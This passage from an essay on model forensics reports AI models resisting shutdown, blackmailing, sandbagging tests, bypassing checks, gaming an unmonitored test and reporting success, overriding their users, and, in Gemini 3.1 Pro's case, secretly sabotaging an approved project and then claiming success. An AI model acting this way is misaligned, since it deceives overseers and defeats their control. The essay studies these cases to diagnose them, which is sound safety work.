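A developer would notice these failures. Repeating the wrong repair until the behaviour stops is more dangerous. Suppose the developer penalises the misinformed agent for disabling working processes until it counts the loss of a working log as 50 instead of 20. Disabling the process is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent leaves it alone and appears cured. But it still has its false belief, and now has a corrupted value as well. If someone later corrects the belief, the agent will disable a process only when the chance of a fault is above 5/6. The developer wanted it to act above 2/3, so it will leave some processes running that are probably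 broken.

Similarly, a developer could stop the reweighted agent from disabling processes by persuading it that only one in twenty is faulty, since the expected value of disabling one would then be 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 5 = −2.75. The agent would start again as soon as it learned the true rate.

The model in the auditing game needs both its beliefs and its objective repaired. If its developers corrected only its beliefs about the 52 biases, it could still exploit the next bias it read about. If they removed only its objective, it would still have false beliefs about reward models and might pass them on to users. The developers could check the repair by telling the model about a new fictional bias and seeing whether its answers change to suit that bias.

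A failed correction doesn't prove that the fault lies in the agent's values. Slocum and colleagues' models kept defending planted facts after being told that their training had included something false, so an agent with good values might need retraining to give up a false belief. Training on correct facts may also not be enough if the false ones have affected the model's character. Training on correct answers only partly reduced the harmful behaviour of Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models.

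Developers who still have the training data and an earlier copy of the model can sometimes repair it without diagnosing whether its beliefs or its values are corrupted. Goodfire removed the 30,000 most suspect of 378,000 preference pairs and retrained OLMo from a copy saved before preference training. Harmful compliance fell by 63%. Reversing the preferred answer in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. Twenty other models had generated the training answers, and removing the material from the worst four reduced harmful compliance by 84%. This approach could in principle remove a planted falsehood as well as a bad reward, because the new copy never learns from the suspect material.

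## Telling a mistake from misalignment in real investigations

Researchers who deliberately poison a model know what they did to it, but people investigating an ordinary model's alarming behaviour start without that knowledge. *Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action, after someone has seen it. Its central question is whether the action was a mistake or misalignment. In a *mistake*, the model causes harm without realising it, whereas in *misalignment*, it knows that an action violates the intent of its user or developer and takes it anyway.

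### How this differs from beliefs and values

The misinformed agent makes a mistake when it disables a working process, and the reweighted agent is misaligned if it knows that its developers would object. But the forensic distinction between a mistake and misalignment depends on what the agent believes people want, and that belief can be right or wrong regardless of what the agent believes about the process.

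| What the agent does | Corrupted belief or value? | Mistake or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Disables a working process that it thinks is faulty | Belief | Mistake |
| Disables it knowing that the developers value the log more than it does | Value | Misalignment |
| Cares too little about the log and assumes that the developers feel the same | Value, plus a false belief about the developers | Neither, strictly |
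| Mistypes a command | Neither | Mistake |
| Refuses a user's order to destroy evidence, as its developers intended | Neither | Knowingly defies the user |

An agent that foresees the loss but wrongly assumes its developers don't care about the log falls between the two definitions. Its values are corrupted, but telling it what the developers want may be enough to stop it if it also values doing what they want.

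Investigators therefore need to find out what an agent believed about other people's wishes, but they don't need to separate all of its probabilities from its utilities. A single action rarely shows what the agent believed about those wishes.

### Hypotheses and interventions

*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies a two-step protocol to six simulated tasks where models misbehave. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the task in ways that should affect the behaviour if an explanation is right. Because nobody knows the model's true motive, they accept an explanation when independent experiments converge on it. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful for this to work, since even a misleading one can suggest what to test.

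The protocol also requires an incident that investigators can replay. They need the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and may need a second language model to imitate any live websites the agent used.

In decision theory, an experiment separates beliefs from values only if it changes one and leaves the other unchanged. Each forensic method assumes that its own version of this condition holds.

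| Method | What it should change or reveal | What the investigator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The beliefs and aims behind the act | The model acts on what it writes |
| Clarifying the instructions | Its belief about what the user wants | Its values stay the same, and don't produce the same change |
| Removing a possible reason | How much that reason matters | The other reasons keep their weight |
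| Varying the effort that a task needs | The cost of doing it properly | Its belief about what the user wants stays the same |
| Changing the oversight | Its belief about getting caught | Its belief about what the user wants stays the same |
| Asking about the same act in the third person | Its belief about whether the act is acceptable | It holds the same belief when it acts |

In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which two different motives could explain the same behaviour. The model DeepSeek R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy explained that it had made a test too easy because the results would be used for autonomous weapons. When later asked whether anything about the test was suspicious, R1 often said no. It might have done this to oppose the weapons or to stay consistent with its earlier copy.

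When the note came from a human employee, R1's deception rate fell from 46.9% to 7.4%, a much larger fall than in other models. R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the difference wasn't due to R1 trusting its own copy more. The researchers then regenerated R1's reasoning, rejecting any sentence about its connection with the earlier copy, and deception fell to 33.0%. These results support the consistency explanation, although the last one suggests that it is incomplete.

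Changing one feature of a task can easily change another. Singh and colleagues tested whether the stakes mattered in a guessing game where a model could cheat by reading a file. When they presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the effect of the stakes may be larger than this drop.

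### When a change of prompt removes the behaviour

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that models working through maths problems would disable a mechanism meant to shut them down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* lists three plausible explanations: self-preservation, ambiguous instructions and a learned habit of finishing tasks no matter what. The resistance disappeared when investigators made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths, which suggested that ambiguous instructions were the cause.

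This is good evidence that the models were confused about their instructions, but weaker evidence that they had no wish to keep running. Suppose two agents each value doing what the user wants at 10, and the second also values staying on at 6. Let p be the probability they give to the shutdown taking priority. The first agent allows the shutdown when 10p > 10(1 − p), which means p > 0.5. The second allows it only when 10p > 10(1 − p) + 6, which means p > 0.8.

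| Probability that the shutdown takes priority | Obedient agent | Agent that also wants to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Resists | Resists |
| 0.7 | Allows it | Resists |
| 0.95 | Allows it | Allows it |

A clear instruction makes both agents comply. Their compliance shows that any wish to keep running was weaker than the wish to obey, which may be all a developer needs to know if instructions will always be clear. An investigator could tell the two agents apart with a vaguer clarification, but would have to know how much it had changed p.

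The best-known blackmail experiment looks more like misalignment. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model learned that a company planned to wipe it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair, and in the wider set of scenarios they acknowledged ethical constraints but went ahead anyway. However, the prompt also included an instruction to analyse what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers later removed that instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Other researchers found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on blackmail.

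The instruction isn't a fact about the world, so removing it doesn't obviously correct a belief. It may have given the model a goal, or only drawn its attention to the threat. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, offer a way to examine such a fall. They split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

harmful-action rate = chance of reaching a decision × chance that the decision is harmful

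A "decision" here means either taking the harmful action or refusing it and giving up the goal. A blackmail rate of 18% could mean that the model reaches a decision in every run and chooses blackmail in 18% of them, or that it reaches a decision in only 20% of runs and chooses blackmail in 90% of those. In the second case, the prompt would have changed how often the model reached a decision but hardly changed what it preferred.

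Jaipersaud and Creager tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the same conflicts in different formats. They found that when the model had to act in a simulated workplace, its low rate of harmful action came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, rather than from refusals. The rate fell further when the model had to discover more of the relevant facts itself. An investigator of the Claude result would likewise need to separate refusals from undecided runs among the 82% without blackmail. They would also need to explain why the other 18% contained blackmail even without the instruction.

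### Several motives at once

Some behaviour has no single cause. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve another company's email asking investors for money. That company's files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email. It never did so when the files contained nothing troubling.

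Removing the ethical content, by making the client track vehicles instead of people, reduced whistleblowing to 35%. Removing legal concerns or the risk to investors had a smaller effect, about ten percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

An investigator who removes reasons one at a time assumes that each contributes a fixed amount to the decision, but the results contradict this. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced whistleblowing from 65% to 59% in the original task, but from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons. The effects also differ when measured as changes in odds. If the model followed Helzner's formula for agents that choose imperfectly, and each reason added a fixed amount to the expected utility of whistleblowing, the move would multiply the odds of whistleblowing by the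 same number in both cases. Instead, it cut the odds by about 23% in the first case and 87% in the second, though a rate as low as 3% is hard to estimate precisely.

How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, investors in 65%, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlord in 11%. A model that only wanted to expose wrongdoing should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was largely trying to protect people with money at stake.

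How often the model mentioned a reason was a poor guide to how much that reason mattered. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors 97% of the time, legal compliance 96% and ethics 84%, but removing the ethical content had the largest effect. The reasons it gave were probably still real considerations.

Even a complete account of these motives wouldn't show that the model's values were corrupted. The model knew that the user wanted a persuasive email and undermined the email, which counts as misalignment with the user. Whether its values departed from the reference agent's depends on whether its developers wanted it to warn investors, which no experiment on the model can establish.

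### Laziness or misunderstanding

The developer's intention was clearer in a task given to Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. The model had to install a check that would block any update containing type errors, a common kind of coding fault, and then submit an update. The code already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the model's own update. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work.

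The model may have been avoiding effort, or it may have thought the user didn't want it to touch the old errors. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. This suggests laziness but doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because a model could reasonably assume that a user who asks for a small update wants five old errors fixed but not five hundred. So they asked the model about the same situation in the third person, and it never recommended leaving the errors alone. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real disposition towards less effortful options.

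The third-person question relies on the model applying the same standard to itself as to others. Kimi K2 Thinking did not do this in the guessing game. When asked at the end of runs in which it had read the secret file, it called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did so when shown the runs as an outside observer. It may have rationalised the act afterwards, or it may have believed at the time that the act was allowed. In either case, its third-person answer about type errors may not reveal the belief it acted on.

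Laziness of this kind is a corrupted value, because the model puts more weight on avoiding effort than its developers would want. It is misalignment only if the model knew that the user would object. To test this, the investigators let the model choose how widely a reviewer would examine its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround, so a model trying to hide the workaround should prefer a narrow review. Kimi K2 Thinking didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

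That is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. *Model Incrimination* acknowledges that such problems limit confidence in its conclusions. A failed prediction is informative only if the test would have caught a model with something to hide, and the investigators had no such model to try it on.

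### The dispute over o3

Singh and colleagues also studied *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. R1 had to answer maths questions and found a document saying that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. It often gave wrong answers on purpose. Its reasoning suggested that it took the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score, though the same behaviour could also be an attempt to protect itself.

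The researchers made two sets of changes to clarify what the user wanted without telling R1 to do its best. One removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, and marked the document's warning as a note for developers. The other moved the warning into a list of past edits, which explained that the consequences still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see them. Either set of changes largely eliminated sandbagging. A more obvious clarification, adding that the researchers wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, worked much less well. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of those runs, often after reasoning its way around the added sentence.

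The two sets of changes also worked on OpenAI's o3, and the post concluded that confusion explained both models' behaviour. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on a larger set of o3 experiments, disagreed. In those experiments, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the score had unrelated consequences. Schoen argued that a merely confused model should have been confused in both cases.

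Singh and colleagues replied that the prompt opened with a statement that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. They argued that only a threat to deployment would conflict with this statement and cause confusion. Schoen then produced results from prompts without the statement. In many of these, o3 still sandbagged when deployment or unlearning was at stake, but showed no statistically significant sandbagging under the unrelated consequences. Singh and colleagues accepted that this met their objection. They had already conceded that their conclusion about o3 was too strong.

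Schoen still disagreed with Singh and colleagues about the original edits. Schoen thought that investigators could nearly always find edits that make bad behaviour disappear, and then blame the behaviour on confusion. Singh and colleagues answered that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 once, so they hadn't searched for edits that worked on o3.

The shutdown example shows why both results can be right. Clarifying the user's wishes would stop a confused model, but it would also stop a model that values deployment but values obedience more. Schoen's experiments varied the consequences instead. This assumes that the model doesn't infer the user's wishes from the consequences, which is easier to defend once the sentence about deployment is removed. The evidence therefore favours Schoen's claim that avoiding these consequences explains some of o3's sandbagging, though it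 doesn't show how much.

### Gaming a task and believing in the result

Clear instructions don't always stop a model from cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well, such as inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty. Telling the models not to exploit the flaw reduced the cheating substantially but did not eliminate it. In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated between 32% and 170% more often than the version without it. Confusion about what the user wanted could explain some of this cheating, but it doesn't easily explain why a model would continue after being explicitly told not to. That could come from a fixed habit or a desire to score well.

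Researchers tried to distinguish those two explanations in DeepSeek v4 Pro. They asked it to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to undo its work if it failed. A test that normally enforced both requirements was temporarily switched off. In one run, the model twice undid changes that altered the dashboard's appearance, which suggests it knew they weren't allowed. Later it noticed again that nothing would check the appearance, made such a change and submitted the work without mentioning it.

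When the researchers replayed the run from just before that decision and added a notice that the test was back on, the cheating disappeared. If the model had been cheating out of habit, regardless of circumstances, it would have continued. A notice that the test was still off had at most a small effect, so the model wasn't just responding to a reminder. In another task, the model cheated less when it expected a senior engineer to review its work than when it expected a simple text-matching script to do so.

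These experiments assume that the notice changes only the model's belief about getting caught. The notice could also change the model's belief about what the user requires, since people usually stop enforcing rules they no longer care about. The model's reasoning included a version of this argument, that the missing test gave it more freedom. But the model had earlier recognised that the appearance should stay the same, and if it thought the change was acceptable, it is hard to explain why it didn't mention it.

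The chain of thought was weaker evidence of a corrupted value than it looked. In a programming task with a faulty test, the model repeatedly decided to be honest and then wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning without the sentences about wanting to pass, cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. The desire might still have been there without those sentences, so the experiment tests only the effect of writing them.

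In another dashboard run, DeepSeek v4 Pro seems to have persuaded itself that it had succeeded. The machine was overloaded and measured loading times ranged from 164 to 811 milliseconds, so the model reasonably decided that the measurements were unreliable. It then estimated the loading time itself, adding 129 milliseconds for one part of the work to a guess of 20 for the rest, for a total of 149.

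If the model believed that figure, it reported success by mistake. But its goal appears to have influenced its belief, as in Mythos 5's motivated reasoning about its targets. An investigator could check this by rerunning the task with a limit of 140 milliseconds and seeing whether the estimate came out at 139.

### Sabotage that the model hid

The clearest evidence of misalignment comes from the summer 2026 case studies by Lynch and colleagues. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that the model would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, and the project leader had overruled it.

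Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would be alerted and restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it in place of the approved data. The job ran normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported a successful run and admitted the substitution only when the project leader asked specifically about unreported changes.

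Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in 8. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly once. The other ten models never did, although many made unauthorised changes and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers had refined the scenario by testing it on some of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, but it secretly sabotaged the project at similar rates with and without such a mention.

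Lynch and colleagues judge whether a model knew what it was doing by considering what it appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. For Gemini, these all suggest that it knew. It had read the final decision, could have refused openly, and planned to avoid notice. According to Smith and colleagues, the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent claims to believe. Gemini's behaviour fits this description, since it reported a successful run after making sure that the run would do nothing.

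This shows that Gemini was misaligned, but not which of its values or beliefs was corrupted. It may have cared more about the other model's consent than its developers intended, or it may have overestimated the harm. The concealment suggests a further fault, since an agent with the intended values would presumably have objected openly even if it expected serious harm.

A test of intention could show what Gemini was trying to achieve. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues under which, roughly, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is certain. If GPT-4 tells someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance, and gives different advice once an ambulance is on its way, it intended them to call one. An investigator could tell Gemini that a technical fault had already blocked the removal. If Gemini then left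 the files alone, it had probably intended to prevent the removal. The test assumes that the news removes no other reason for acting, and it wouldn't show whether Gemini knew that the act was forbidden.

Another case study is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder tell investors that $180,000 was left to distribute. The company's files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send investors the notice yet. When the founder asked it to tidy the records, GPT-5.5 removed the line about the transfer, but it never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud.

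In a similar run, the same model recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. That shows it could recognise the fraud, but not that it did so in the first run. A model can have all the relevant facts and still fail to connect them. GPT-5.5 did refuse a later request to invent board approval for the payment, which suggests it understood some of what was happening by then.

### A trial with two matched models

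Most forensic investigations so far have found a more innocent explanation than the behaviour first suggested. This may be because current models are rarely misaligned in the ways researchers fear, or because the methods are better at finding innocent explanations than bad intent, as one reader of Singh and colleagues' post suggested. The o3 dispute gives some support to the second possibility, since the original experiments missed evidence that a different set of experiments had found.

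Researchers have proposed testing the methods on two models that take the same harmful action, one on purpose and the other by mistake. An investigator who doesn't know which is which writes a report on each, and a third party judges whether the report proves misalignment. A good method should lead the third party to find proof of misalignment in the first model but not in the second.

In an early attempt, two models each had to repay a friend. One had secret instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by a single letter. The other did the task honestly, and the researchers then replaced the right address with the wrong one throughout its transcript. Both transcripts end with the same payment, but only the first model knew the money was going to the wrong person.

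The investigator mustn't see the secret instructions or the model's private reasoning, since either could give the answer away. Even then, this pair may be too easy to tell apart. Adding the friend's real address to the task would probably make the honest model notice the discrepancy, while the other model would have a reason to ignore it. A harder trial would use a pair like the misinformed and reweighted agents, which act alike not just in one situation but whenever the results depend only on whether the process is faulty. It would show whether investigators know to try something like stipulating a probability.

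A method that passed the trial might still fail in a real investigation, because a motive acquired in training might leave different traces from one written into a model's prompt as secret instructions. But a method that failed the trial would be hard to trust in a real investigation.

### Choosing a response before the diagnosis is certain

A developer usually has to act before the investigation is conclusive. A mistake may need only clearer instructions or a filter on dangerous commands, while misalignment calls for restricting, monitoring and probably retraining the model.

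If a developer treats misalignment as a mistake, the cause stays in place and the developer may wrongly believe the problem is solved. Clarifying the instructions could stop the behaviour in the case under investigation while the same motive causes harm elsewhere. Treating a mistake as misalignment wastes money, takes a useful system out of service, and makes people less likely to believe the next warning, which may be real.

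The costs are unequal, so the likelier diagnosis doesn't always determine the better response. Suppose they are as follows, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if it was a mistake | Cost if it was misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instructions and add a filter | 1 | 100 |
| Restrict, monitor and retrain the model | 20 | 30 |

If m is the probability of misalignment, the lenient response has an expected loss of 1 + 99m and the strict one 20 + 10m. The strict response has the lower expected loss when m is above about 0.21, so a developer who is 75% sure that the model made a mistake should still choose it.

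The same figures show what an investigation is worth. Suppose m is 0.2, and an investigation would flag 80% of misaligned models as misaligned, along with 10% of models that had only made a mistake. Without the investigation, the better response has an expected cost of 20.8. If the developer follows the investigation's verdict, the expected cost falls to 11.1, so the investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than 9.7.

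If an investigation rarely detects misalignment, finding none is little reassurance. If it detected only half of the misaligned models and m began at 0.4, finding no misalignment would lower m only to 0.27, and the developer should still choose the strict response. It is unclear how much reassurance to take from Kimi K2 Thinking's failure to choose the narrow review, because nobody knows how often that test would expose a model with something to hide.

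Developers also have options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. They can monitor it more closely and accept slower work, or give their safety team more staff and computing power. Some safeguards work whether the cause is a mistake or misalignment. In the dashboard task, a mandatory test of speed and appearance would have caught DeepSeek v4 Pro both when it knowingly broke the rules and when it had convinced itself that it had succeeded.
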